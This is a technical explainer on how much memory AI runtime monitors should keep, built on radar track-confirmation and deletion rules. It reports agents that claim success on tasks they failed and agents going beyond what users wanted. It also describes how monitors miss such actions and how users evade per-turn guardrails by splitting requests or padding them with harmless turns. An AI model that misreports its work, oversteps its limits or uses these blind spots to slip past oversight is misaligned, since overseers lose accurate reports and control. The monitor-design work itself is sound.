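# How long an AI monitor should remember: false alarms, detection delay and stale beliefs

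## How a monitor with memory works and how it goes wrong

A runtime monitor is a program that watches an AI system while it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when it finds signs of trouble. Developers attach monitors to chatbots, robots and AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands or operating a computer. The trouble may be an agent that is stuck, a command that would delete someone's files, or a user who is collecting forbidden instructions through a series of harmless-looking questions. A single observation is usually weak evidence of any of these, so some designers give the monitor a memory of earlier observations. A monitor with a short memory reacts to stray signals, while one with a long memory may be late to detect a real change and may keep relying on a conclusion that is no longer true.

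Radar and sonar engineers faced this choice long before AI agents existed. A radar echo may come from an aircraft, rain or a bird. Engineers have to decide how many echoes the tracking software should require before it shows an aircraft on the operator's screen, and how many antenna sweeps without an echo it should allow before removing the aircraft.

### The monitor loop

A monitor with memory repeatedly observes, updates a stored belief, compares that belief with a threshold, and acts if the belief has crossed it. A "belief" here is just a number or a label that the program carries from one observation to the next.

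In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for agents that operate a desktop computer. At every step it reads the screenshot, the agent's written reasoning, the action and a few quantities such as how long the step took. It combines six signals into a score for that step, which rises with signs of difficulty. It then subtracts a fixed allowance of 0.5 from the score and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero (the CUSUM rule). When the total reaches the threshold, it raises an alarm. Kumar and colleagues tested the monitor on 361 tasks. The agent failed 71 and claimed success at the end of 64 of those, so its own reports were nearly useless as a warning.

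Designers decide separately what the alarm triggers. Kumar and colleagues used theirs to bring in a stronger model. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's monitor also uses a different kind of memory, reviewing the agent's whole trajectory as it develops, while the monitor in *CURA* keeps a running total.

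### Why a monitor without memory is hard to live with

Suppose a monitor judges each step by itself and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, a run of 100 harmless steps has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of at least one false alarm, and the average run has five. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designer would have to cut the error rate per step about a hundredfold, to 0.05%. A threshold that strict would also miss many of the weaker signs of real trouble.

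*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Eight language models checked 237 physics solutions written by other models. In one condition, the checker saw a solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and a flag on any step was enough to reject the whole solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the most sound solutions, about 82%, and Claude Fable 5 rejected the fewest, 3.3%. The checkers could reread earlier steps, but they carried no score from one verdict to the next, so nothing could offset a single bad verdict. Reading the complete solution once gave slightly better results (a balanced accuracy of 0.637 against 0.614), but the two conditions differ in several ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of memory.

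In practice, a monitor's errors are correlated. A monitor that misreads one kind of harmless command will tend to misread it every time, so false alarms cluster in some runs and are absent from others. The share of healthy runs with at least one false alarm is therefore lower than it would be if errors were independent, though it still grows with run length.

A designer can also leave the false alarms in place and make them cheap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks the commands of a coding agent. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. With independent errors, a session of 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's answer is that a block does not end the session: the agent receives the reason and tries another way, so a mistake usually costs one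 retry. (The 0.4% belongs to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now gives Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.)

### What memory changes

A monitor with memory can wait for several observations to agree before it raises an alarm. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a fault. A stray signal raises the total a little and the ordinary steps after it bring it back down, but a real fault keeps producing signals, so the total keeps rising. Each observation usually changes the total by its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the observation's probability if there is a fault divided by its probability if there is none.

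Suppose a monitor flags 30% of a failed agent's steps and 5% of a healthy agent's. Each flag then adds ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 1.79 to the log-likelihood ratio for failure, and each step without a flag adds ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ −0.305, so it takes about six quiet steps to cancel one flag. Three flags in five steps give 3 × 1.79 − 2 × 0.305 ≈ 4.76, which means the pattern is about 117 times as probable from a failed agent as from a healthy one. Whether the agent has probably failed also depends on how common failure is. If one agent in a hundred fails, the five steps raise the probability of failure from 1% to 54%. A single flag would raise it only to about 6%.

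This makes detection slower. With the threshold at 4.76, two flags can never be enough to trigger an alarm. A failed agent raises the total by about 0.32 a step on average, so the alarm comes about 15 steps after the failure. A memoryless monitor using the same flags would have gone off after three or four.

Logarithms turn the multiplication of probabilities into addition, so a monitor can keep one running sum. But the sum is only right when each observation brings fresh information. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot becomes overconfident if it combines correlated measurements as if they were independent. Language models are a hard case because each prompt may depend on earlier answers and users adapt to what they have received, as Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*.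 An agent waiting for a slow web page might trigger the same flag ten times for one innocent reason, and a monitor with memory that adds 1.79 each time would count one piece of evidence ten times.

Besides filtering noise, memory lets a monitor detect trouble that does not appear in any single observation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a class of conversations in which every turn, scored alone, stays below the per-turn threshold, while a score that includes the history crosses a session threshold. A user who splits a forbidden request into acceptable questions produces such a conversation. After trouble with a long-running model inside the company, OpenAI also came to the view that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

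### Stale suspicion and stale clearance

A monitor's stored belief can persist when it is wrong, either as stale suspicion (continued belief in a problem that has ended or never existed) or as stale clearance (continued belief that all is well after a problem has begun).

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how old false alarms can add up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty across a session, the agent stops working autonomously and a person has to approve its actions. The limit of twenty can catch an agent that keeps returning to a forbidden goal with harmless work in between. But with 0.4% of harmless calls wrongly blocked, a session of only harmless calls would also reach twenty blocks, after about 5,000 calls on average. Most of those blocks would be old by then, and none would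 be evidence of wrongdoing. A third-party guide, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, adds that earlier blocks no longer count once a person approves a prompted action, because the approval resets the counters.

Stale suspicion thus causes false alarms of its own, and more memory does not always reduce them. Suppose the 5% monitor raises an alarm after five flags in a run, however far apart. If its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in 56% of healthy 100-step runs and 97% of healthy 200-step runs. A rule that uses only the last three steps, and requires a flag on all three, raises a false alarm in about 1% of healthy 100-step runs, but it is much slower to detect real failures. If a failed agent is flagged on 30% of its steps, it takes about 51 steps on average to get three flags in a row, and about 17 to get five in total.

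A monitor's suspicion can also start with a real problem and persist after the problem is resolved. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, 45% of the successful runs contained remarks such as "not working" or "different approach". Many of those agents had presumably hit a difficulty and got past it. Their monitor subtracts an allowance of 0.5 at each step, so suspicion raised by early trouble can fade.

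The classifier's misses are the best example of stale clearance. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% (about nine) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier sign of consent as covering it. For instance, the user had approved a similar action, but that approval did not extend to the new command. The sample is small, but Anthropic also tried to correct the fault by rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

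A simple running sum can also build up clearance. In the log-likelihood example, a healthy agent lowers the total by about 0.2 per step, so after 100 healthy steps an unrestricted sum is near −20. If the agent then starts to fail, the sum takes about 76 steps to reach the threshold instead of 15. Kumar and colleagues prevent this by not letting the sum fall below zero.

### The life of a radar track

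Radar tracking software stores its beliefs as tracks. A track is a hypothesis, which the software keeps updating, that a particular target exists, together with its history of hits and misses. According to radartutorial.eu's *Track Initiation*, an echo that fits no existing track starts a new, tentative one. The operator does not see tentative tracks, which keeps false tracks off the screen but delays the first report of a real aircraft. Once enough further echoes have matched the track, the software confirms and displays it. The most common confirmation rule counts hits over the last few scans.

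To match echoes to a target, the software predicts where the target should be at the next scan and draws a gate around that position. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a gate wide enough to admit 99% of genuine echoes. If the gate is empty, the track coasts, which means the software keeps moving it along its expected path, widens the uncertainty around it and lowers a survival score. A new echo inside the gate restores the track. If none comes, the software deletes the track when the score falls below a threshold, or after a fixed number of seconds or frames.

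Clutter is echoes from things that are not targets, and some of it comes back at every scan. A radar may therefore keep a clutter map, which stops it from starting tracks where unwanted echoes are strong. The map can also follow a large bird so that the tracker does not keep opening new tracks on it.

An AI monitor's suspicion goes through similar stages. Kumar and colleagues took their running total from statistical change detection, and Mishra and colleagues compare their session score with dialogue-state tracking, in which a program records what a user has asked for so far. The radar analogy below is separate from both.

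| Radar | Has this agent failed? | Is someone misusing this account? |
|---|---|---|
| Target: an aircraft | A task that the agent will not complete | A user working towards a forbidden result |
| Scan: one sweep of the antenna | One step of the run | One turn of a conversation, or one session |
| Hit: an echo inside the gate | A repeated action, or a remark about going in circles | A turn that drifts from the stated purpose or adds a sensitive detail |
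| Clutter: rain, birds | A difficulty that the agent overcomes | Innocent questions on a similar subject |
| Tentative track | A raised score below the threshold | A raised score below the threshold |
| Confirmed track | An alarm | A warning, a stricter filter or a human review |
| Deleted track | A score that has fallen back to zero | A suspicion that has faded or that a reviewer has dismissed |

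Innocent conversations can produce a stronger signal than hostile ones. One of Mishra and colleagues' signals adds up the names and other identifying details that a conversation has mentioned. Their innocent test conversations included some about Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and these could score higher on that signal than the hostile conversations, whose targets were fictional.

The analogy with radar is weakest on misses. A radar tracker predicts where the aircraft should appear next, so finding nothing there is evidence against the track. Monitors of agents and accounts seldom have such a prediction. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and then spends thirty steps on ordinary editing, the editing is no evidence that the deletion was harmless. A person misusing an account can also deliberately put harmless turns between the harmful ones. It is therefore harder to decide how much a quiet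 step should reduce suspicion in an AI monitor than in a radar tracker, and a rule borrowed from radar for deleting tracks may discard suspicions too readily.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

Publications on monitors report false-alarm rates in different units. The rate per step is the share of harmless observations that set off the alarm, such as the classifier's 0.4% of tool calls. The rate per session, run or episode is the share of healthy runs with at least one alarm. Kumar and colleagues report 6.6% in this unit, and *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), a paper on robots, also counts over the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the probability of a false alarm anywhere in an episode to at most a set limit, α. The monitor multiplies the evidence from successive steps and raises an alarm when the product reaches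 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

People who must answer the alarms care more about the false alarm rate per unit of time, such as an hour, which is the rate per step multiplied by the number of steps in that time. The average run length is the mean number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a memoryless monitor with independent errors, it is one divided by the rate per step, which gives 20 observations at 5% and 250 at 0.4%.

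A monitor with a long average run length can still raise a false alarm eventually. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, compare this with a stricter guarantee, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit even on an endless stream. In the problem they study, where normal behavior is not known in advance, a detector that meets the stricter guarantee has some chance of never detecting a real change, so its average delay is infinite. They instead give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

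Published false alarm rates need to be in the same unit before they can be compared. Kumar and colleagues report 6.6% per run, while Anthropic reports 0.4% per action. Kumar and colleagues' agent took 6,883 actions in 361 runs, and the failed runs were 2.4 times as long as the others, so a successful run had about 15 actions. Spread evenly over those actions, 6.6% per run is about 0.45% per action. The conversion is rough and the two monitors look for different things, but most of the apparent sixteenfold gap came from the difference in units. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, but that figure can't be compared with the other two because it counts justified blocks as well as mistaken ones.

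A monitor's false alarm rate can also change when the data changes. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, set one type of monitor to a 5% false alarm rate on validation data, but the rate in use was 26.5%.

Detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a real change and the alarm. Saha and Ramdas average it over the cases in which the detector had not already gone off before the change. Measuring it requires knowing when the change happened, and with AI agents often nobody knows. Kumar and colleagues learned that a run had failed only when it was over, so they counted back from the end. Their monitor caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end. *Progress Probes P^2* averages the time of the alarm over the failed runs in which an alarm sounded. This average and Kumar's median both leave out the failures that the monitor missed, so a monitor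 that catches only the obvious cases can look fast. Units also vary. *Many Steps into One* (2026) monitors stored routines that an agent may keep reusing after they have gone out of date, and it measures delay in uses. Its best rule takes 195 uses to detect a partly outdated routine, at one false alarm per 10,000 healthy uses. How long that is in time depends on how often the agent uses the routine.

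An alarm can come after only a short delay and still be too late to help. *RESCUE* compares the time of each alarm with the point after which stopping the robot can no longer rescue the run. That point often comes so early that, in one set of tests, an alarm at a random moment came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

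## The M-of-N rule for confirming a radar track

Under the M-of-N rule, the usual counting rule for radar tracks, the software confirms a tentative track once at least M of the last N scans have produced a hit. Radartutorial.eu gives three of five as typical values. The rule needs very little memory because the software stores only a hit or a miss for each of the last N scans. Older scans have no effect.

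### From the first echo to deletion

MathWorks' *Introduction to Track Logic*, a guide to the company's tracking software, gives an example. An unmatched detection opens a tentative track and counts as its first hit. The next four scans bring a miss, a hit, a miss and a hit. That makes three hits in five scans, so the software confirms the track. When the target then disappears, the software coasts the track and deletes it at the sixth miss in a row. Under another setting, which deletes a track after five misses in any six consecutive scans, the software deletes the same track at the fourth straight miss, because the six-scan window still includes an earlier miss.

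An airport radar produces so much data that it needs a rule of this kind. Stone and Anderson (1989), in *Advances in Primary-Radar Technology*, describe the Moving Target Detector, the design behind the ASR-9 radars at major US airports. The antenna turns once every 4.8 seconds, and on each turn, or scan, the processor computes more than four million filter outputs. Even if only one in 100,000 of these crosses the threshold by chance, the radar makes about 40 false detections per scan. A controller who saw them all would have to pick out the aircraft from a new set of false dots every few seconds. Stone and Anderson's requirements allow 20 false alarms per scan to enter the tracking stage and one to leave it. Their tracker displays a target only after matching it to a track on two scans, and it drops a track after three scans without a match.

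With a 3-of-5 rule and 4.8 seconds per scan, an aircraft appears at least 9.6 seconds after its first echo. At 250 knots, it travels two-thirds of a nautical mile in that time. In the ASR-9, this delay affects only some aircraft. Evans (1996), in *ASR-9 Processor Augmentation Card Scan-Scan Correlator Algorithms*, explains that most reports come with a reply from the aircraft's transponder, or should, and that the tracker filters only reports based on an echo alone.

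### What counting does to noise

If each scan produces a hit with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least M hits in N scans is

P = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = M to i = N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to place i hits among N scans.

Suppose noise puts a hit in a track's gate on 5% of scans and a real aircraft does so on 70%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, noise produces exactly three hits with probability 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%. Four hits add 0.003% and five add almost nothing, so the rule confirms about 0.12% of noise windows. For the aircraft, the probabilities of three, four and five hits are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to 84%. The aircraft is therefore about 720 times as likely as noise to be confirmed over five scans, compared with 14 times as likely to produce a hit on a single scan.

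The same exponents make the rule sensitive to changes in the noise rate. If rain doubles the rate of noise hits to 10%, the rule confirms 0.86% of noise windows, more than seven times the previous share.

### One window or many

These figures are for a fixed window of five scans chosen in advance. A tracker usually opens its window when a hit arrives, so it already has one of the three hits and needs two more from the next four scans. Noise then meets the rule in 1.4% of windows and an aircraft in 92%. The 1.4% is higher than the 0.12% for a fixed window because it applies only to windows that open with a hit, and noise produces a hit on only one scan in twenty.

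It is not always clear which kind of window a published figure is based on. MathWorks' *Assessing Performance with the Tracker Operating Characteristic* prints the formula for a fixed window, but its accompanying program assumes that the first hit has already happened. The program gives about 0.7 as the hit probability a 2-of-3 rule needs to confirm 90% of targets. Under the printed formula, 0.7 confirms only 78%, and confirming 90% takes about 0.8.

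With a sliding window, the software checks the latest five scans after every new scan. Each check is another chance for noise to produce a false track, although the windows overlap. A Markov chain calculation like the one described below gives an average of about 1,600 scans before a false track appears in a patch of empty sky. If the software checked separate blocks of five scans instead, the average would be about 4,300.

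Sixteen hundred scans take more than two hours, but a radar watches many patches of sky at once. With 1,000 independent patches, each with a 5% chance of a noise hit per scan, the sliding 3-of-5 rule produces about 470 false tracks an hour, or one every eight seconds. The same calculation would apply to a company running a monitor with a 5% error rate on 1,000 AI agents, with steps in place of scans.

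For this reason, the US requirement for the ASR-9, which Evans quotes, applies to the whole radar. The tracker must output fewer than 1.0 false confirmed reports per scan (750 an hour), averaged over an hour, and fewer than ten under extreme conditions. The requirement counts reports, so a false track counts again on every scan that adds a report to it.

### Four rules compared

Some trackers use a two-stage rule. In an example from Hendeby and Karlsson's *Target Tracking* (2019), a track needs hits on both of its first two scans and then on at least two of the next three. The table compares this rule with three simpler ones, again with hit probabilities of 0.05 for noise and 0.7 for an aircraft. The percentages are for one fixed window. The averages are for a sliding window, except with the two-stage rule, where the tracker starts over after each failed attempt.

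| Rule | Noise windows confirmed | Aircraft windows confirmed | Earliest confirmation | Average scans to a false track, per patch | Average scans to confirm an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 49% | Scan 2 | 420 | 3.5 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 78% | Scan 2 | 225 | 3.0 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 84% | Scan 3 | 1,608 | 4.5 |
| 2-of-2, then 2-of-3 | 0.0018% | 38% | Scan 4 | 58,000 | 7.5 |

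In a fixed window, the 3-of-5 rule confirms fewer false tracks from noise and more real aircraft than either of the shorter rules. However, it cannot confirm a track before the third scan, and on average it takes at least one scan longer to do so than the shorter rules.

The 38% figure makes the two-stage rule look worse than it is, because an aircraft that fails the test is still there on the next scan, and the tracker can open another tentative track for it. On average, the rule takes three more scans than 3-of-5 to confirm an aircraft, about 14 seconds, but it reduces false tracks 36-fold. On the radar with 1,000 patches, that means about 13 false tracks an hour instead of 470. Whether the extra delay is acceptable depends on how close the aircraft may be when the radar first detects it.

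A designer can also recover some of the lost detections with a better sensor. In MathWorks' calculation for a car radar with 100,000 cells, changing from 2-of-4 to 3-of-4 cuts the expected number of false tracks from 18 to at most one. But to keep confirming 90% of real targets, the radar needs a hit probability of 0.81 instead of 0.55, which requires a stronger signal.

### The full distribution of the delay

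Some tracks take much longer to confirm than the average of 4.5 scans. To find out how long, engineers model the rule as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. For a sliding 3-of-5 rule, the state is the pattern of hits and misses over the last four scans. An unconfirmed track can have at most two hits in those scans, so there are eleven possible patterns, plus a twelfth state for "confirmed". At each scan, a third hit within five scans moves the track to the confirmed state, and any other result moves it to the next pattern.

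The calculation starts with all the probability on the empty pattern and spreads it over the states one scan at a time. The probability in the confirmed state after n scans is the probability that the tracker has confirmed the aircraft by then. With a hit probability of 0.7, it is 34% after three scans, 65% after four and 84% after five. It then rises more slowly, to 89% after six, 93% after seven and 95% after eight. So one aircraft in twenty is still missing from the screen after eight scans, more than half a minute after the radar could first have detected it.

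Kovacich (1993), in *Track acquisition performance analysis*, derived the expected time to a firm track as the expected time for the Markov chain to first reach a given state. A Markov chain can also account for the gate widening after a miss, which the binomial formula ignores. In MathWorks' car radar, the gate grows from 1 cell to 51, then 124 and then 225 as the time since the last hit increases. A stray echo is more likely to fall inside a wider gate, so the order of hits and misses matters. MathWorks warns that the binomial formula is therefore too optimistic when there is clutter. *Evaluation of automatic track formation with cascaded logic* (1989) had already used a Markov chain for a counting rule with gates that grow after a miss.

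### Deleting a track

Deletion is the reverse problem, in which the tracker must decide how many misses to allow before it drops a track. If the hit probability is 0.7, the radar misses an aircraft on three given scans with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. But the tracker checks after every scan, and three misses in a row occur after about 51 scans on average. A rule that deletes at the third consecutive miss would therefore lose a real aircraft about every four minutes.

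The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of waiting for more misses before dropping a track. A dead track is one whose target has gone. The last column assumes that noise still puts a hit in the gate on 5% of scans and that each such hit restarts the count of misses.

| Misses in a row before deletion | Chance that an aircraft is missed on that many given scans | Average life of a real aircraft's track | Average survival of a dead track |
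|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 51 scans (4 minutes) | 3.3 scans (16 seconds) |
| 4 | 0.81% | 175 scans (14 minutes) | 4.6 scans (22 seconds) |
| 5 | 0.24% | 586 scans (47 minutes) | 5.8 scans (28 seconds) |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1,958 scans (2.6 hours) | 7.2 scans (35 seconds) |

On these figures, each extra miss required to drop a track more than triples the life of a real track and adds little more than one scan to the life of a dead one. The added delay is much longer in heavy clutter. If noise puts a hit in the gate on 30% of scans, the six-miss rule keeps a dead track for 25 scans on average, or two minutes, while the three-miss rule keeps it for about six scans. Meanwhile, the controller may see an aircraft that is not there, which is the radar equivalent of a monitor's stale suspicion.

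Stone and Anderson's tracker drops a track after three misses, but their radar had to detect a small aircraft with probability 0.9. At that rate, three misses in a row happen only once in about 1,100 scans, or an hour and a half. The number of misses to allow depends on how often the radar detects a real target. Hendeby and Karlsson mention a much stricter rule, which deletes a track that has missed two of its last three scans. An aircraft with a hit probability of 0.7 would meet that condition in 22% of sets of three scans, so the rule suits only a sensor that rarely misses.

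Designers of AI monitors often face a harder problem. If a failed agent shows a warning sign on only 30% of its steps, there is a 34% chance that three given steps will show no sign, and a 12% chance that six will show none. A rule borrowed from an airport radar that cleared suspicion after three steps without a sign would soon clear most of the failed agents.

All these figures also assume that misses are independent. A target that fades for several scans at a time produces long runs of misses more often than the table implies.

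### When the same error repeats

Independence matters even more for false alarms. Suppose 5% of healthy agents have some harmless feature, such as an odd folder name, that sets off the monitor at every step, and the other 95% never set it off. The error rate per step is still 5%, but a 3-of-5 rule now reports a fault in 5% of healthy agents, instead of the 0.12% it would if errors were independent. Requiring fifty flags out of fifty would not lower that rate.

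Real monitors probably fall between the two extremes, and even a small share of repeating errors raises the false-alarm rate considerably. If a tenth of the errors repeat and the rest are independent, the 3-of-5 rule reports a fault in 0.59% of healthy agents, five times the binomial figure. If half of them repeat, it reports a fault in 2.5% of healthy agents.

A designer can use records of healthy runs to check whether a monitor's errors are independent. If they are, a monitor that flags 5% of all steps should also flag about 5% of the steps that come right after a flag. If it flags 40% of them, the binomial formula doesn't hold for that monitor. A more direct check is to apply the whole rule to the healthy runs and count how many it wrongly confirms.

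Radar engineers do not leave repeating echoes to the counting rule. Before Stone and Anderson's tracker sees any data, the processor averages the clutter in each range cell over 10 to 20 scans and sets the detection threshold for stationary echoes accordingly, so a hill that reflects strongly on every scan has to exceed its own usual level. The tracker in one version, MTD-II, also suppresses any target that never moves more than a quarter of a mile from where its track began. (This would presumably hide a hovering helicopter as well, and the feature is optional in the ASR-9.)

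Birds are harder to remove because they do move, and their echoes can be as strong as those of small aircraft. The processor counts weak reports in each area and raises the threshold where there are too many. It keeps one count over about 200 seconds, which gives a stable estimate for long-lasting flights of birds, and another over about 5 seconds, which lets the radar respond when a flock suddenly takes off.

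These remedies work without a larger M or N because engineers know something about what causes the errors. Hills don't move, and birds reflect weakly and fly in flocks. The nearest equivalent for an AI monitor would be to count repeated flags with the same cause as one flag. To do that, the monitor would have to record why it raised each flag as well as when.

### The rule in recent designs

Engineers still build trackers around the rule. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, simulated a radar in which a neural network learns to divide time between following known targets and scanning for new ones. The radar confirms new tracks with what they call the standard M-of-N model, set to 3-of-4.

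In their description, a tracker needs to store only a short buffer of letters for each possible target, with V for a scan with a matching detection and X for a scan without one. VVV, VVXV and VXVV all confirm a track. The radar clears the buffer when three detections in four scans are no longer possible, as with VXX. VXVX also fails, but its second V could still be the first hit of a successful window. The radar therefore drops the first two letters and keeps VX, so that a real target with an unlucky start doesn't lose a useful hit.

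The simulated radar can follow only a fixed number of targets at once. When it reaches that limit, it cannot start a new track until an old one ends. A dead track can therefore keep the radar from following a real target.

*Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (Cellina, Corno and Savaresi, 2025) describes a counting rule used on a driverless racing car that overtook other cars at up to 275 km/h. The tracker puts an "accepted" state between tentative and confirmed, and reports only confirmed tracks. A track needs a higher count of recent hits to become confirmed than to survive afterwards. This gap, called hysteresis, stops a track near the threshold from repeatedly appearing and disappearing.

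The M-of-N rule ignores useful evidence about how well the hits fit a plausible path. Orguner's *Target Tracking* shows two tracks with hits on the same scans, which the rule treats as equivalent regardless of fit. Any echo inside the gate counts as a full hit, whether it lies exactly where the software expected the aircraft or just inside the edge.

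## Track scores and the probability that a target still exists

A tracker can account for how well each echo fits the track by keeping a score instead of a count. The track score compares the possibility that everything the radar has received on a track came from one target with the possibility that all of it was false. Unlike an M-of-N count, the score includes every scan since the track began. This makes it better than the count at confirming tracks but, without some correction, much worse at deleting them.

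### How the score adds up

Orguner defines the score, L, as the logarithm of the probability of the first explanation divided by the probability of the second. Each scan then adds its log-likelihood ratio:

L(new) = L(old) + ln [ p(observation | target) / p(observation | no target) ]

Suppose again that an aircraft produces a hit on 70% of scans and noise does so on 5%. A hit then adds ln(0.70/0.05) ≈ 2.64 to the score and a miss adds ln(0.30/0.95) ≈ −1.15, so one hit makes up for a little more than two misses.

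These are averages over all hits. In the full version, the value of a hit depends on how far the echo lies from the position that the software predicted. Suppose the position is two-dimensional, the gate admits 99% of genuine echoes, and there are 0.05 false echoes per gate on average. An echo exactly at the predicted position then adds about 4.2 to the score, while one at the edge of the gate subtracts about 0.4. Orguner points out that deletion based on the score can therefore remove a confirmed track that still gets echoes inside its gate, if they keep landing far from the predicted position.

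### Wald's two thresholds

The tracker compares the score with two thresholds, one for confirming a tentative track and one for deleting it. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test has no fixed number of observations and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. The designer chooses α, the tolerated probability of confirming a false track, and β, the tolerated probability of deleting a real one. The rule is then:

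- confirm the track if L ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α]
- delete the track if L ≤ ln[β/(1 − α)]
- otherwise keep it tentative and wait for the next scan.

With a tolerance of 0.1% for false confirmation and 5% for wrongful deletion, the upper threshold is ln(0.95/0.001) ≈ 6.86 and the lower is ln(0.05/0.999) ≈ −3.0. Designers often set the score to zero when the first echo opens the track. Three more hits in a row then raise it to 7.92 and confirm the track, while three straight misses lower it to −3.46 and delete the track. If hits and misses alternate, starting with a hit, the score gains about 1.5 every two scans and crosses the upper threshold on the seventh scan.

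Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end at each threshold gives this test's exact performance. It confirms 96.7% of the tentative tracks that belong to an aircraft and 0.03% of those that belong to noise. Both error rates are below the designer's tolerances because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. The 3-of-5 rule, also counted from an opening hit, confirms 92% of aircraft and 1.4% of noise. The score test takes 5.3 further scans on average to confirm an aircraft, compared with 2.6 for the counting rule when that rule succeeds. At 4.8 seconds per scan, the difference is about 13 seconds.

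The probability that a confirmed track is real still depends on how common real targets are. At a score of 6.86, the observations are about 950 times as probable from an aircraft as from noise, so if only one in a thousand of the echoes that start tracks comes from an aircraft, the track is about as likely to be false as real. Orguner gives a starting value for the score that can account for this. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new-target rate to the false-echo rate, plus a constant that the designer can tune.

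### Why old evidence keeps a dead track alive

After a track is confirmed, a high score can delay its deletion. Suppose a track has had 20 hits in a row, giving it a score of 52.8, and the aircraft then lands. Each miss subtracts 1.15, so the score doesn't reach the deletion threshold until the 49th straight miss. An airport radar would keep showing the aircraft to the controller for almost four minutes after it was gone.

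The delay grows with the length of the track. An aircraft with a 70% hit rate raises its score by 1.5 per scan on average, so an hour of tracking brings the score to about 1,130. Deleting the track would then take 78 minutes of uninterrupted misses.

The arithmetic is correct. After 20 hits and 40 misses, "all of this came from one target" is still a much better explanation than "all of this was noise", because noise would almost never produce 20 hits in a row. But the score compares only those two explanations, and neither includes a target that was there and has gone. Wald's test is for choosing between two hypotheses that stay true or false throughout, and it works well for deciding whether a new track is real. It doesn't fit the question of whether the target is still there, because that answer can change from one scan to the next.

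In an AI monitor, the same fault would produce stale suspicion, which would last longer the stronger the original evidence had been.

Hendeby and Karlsson, in *Target Tracking Le 3* (2019), compare the problem to "integrator windup" in control engineering. A controller that adds up past errors can accumulate such a large total that it keeps pushing in the same direction long after the error has changed sign. They list several remedies:

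- A sliding window adds up only the last N scans. With N = 10, a track with a perfect record is deleted after eight straight misses.
- A forgetting factor multiplies the old score by a number below one before each new observation. With a factor of 0.9, the score can never exceed 26.4.
- A cap stops the score from rising above a chosen value. If the cap is the confirmation threshold of 6.86, deletion takes nine misses.
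- A limit on the fall from the highest score deletes the track when the score has dropped too far below its peak.

The confirmation and deletion thresholds have to suit the forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.6, an endless run of hits would raise the score only to 6.6, and an endless run of misses would lower it only to −2.9. If the thresholds were 6.86 for confirmation and −3.0 for deletion, the tracker could do neither.

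### Deleting on a fall from the peak

Orguner attributes the last remedy to the radar engineer Samuel Blackman. The tracker stores each track's highest score so far and deletes the track when its current score falls more than a set amount below that. To choose the amount, the designer picks an event that should end a track, such as five misses in a row, and calculates how far it would lower the score.

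If the limit is a fall of 5 from the peak score, a track survives four straight misses, which lower its score by 4.61. The fifth miss brings the fall to 5.76, and the tracker deletes the track. This happens whether the peak was 7 or 1,000. Page's test, a method from statistical quality control, formalizes the same idea.

The rule resembles deletion after five consecutive misses, except that one hit does not erase all the earlier misses. A hit after four misses recovers only 2.64 of the 4.61 the track has lost, so three more misses are enough to delete it, whereas the counting rule would require another five. An occasional echo off a bird or a patch of rain therefore does less to prolong a dead track.

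Limiting the fall means that the tracker sometimes deletes a real aircraft's track, because the radar can miss the aircraft on several scans close together. With a hit rate of 70%, the score falls by more than 5 about once every 530 scans, or 42 minutes, and the tracker loses a real track. The uncorrected score would almost never lose a well-established aircraft. The benefit of the limit is that the tracker deletes a dead track after 5.7 scans on average, if noise still produces a hit on 5% of scans.

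### The probability that the target still exists

Another approach is to include the missing explanation in the calculation. *Integrated probabilistic data association* is a tracking method that maintains an existence probability, the probability that a track's target still exists. It extends an earlier method, probabilistic data association, which updates a track with all the echoes in its gate, weighting each by the probability that it came from the target. Petersen and Beard (2021) explain in *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* that Wald's test, as trackers normally use it, did not fit the earlier method because it assumes that at most one echo per scan belongs to the track, so researchers added an existence probability.

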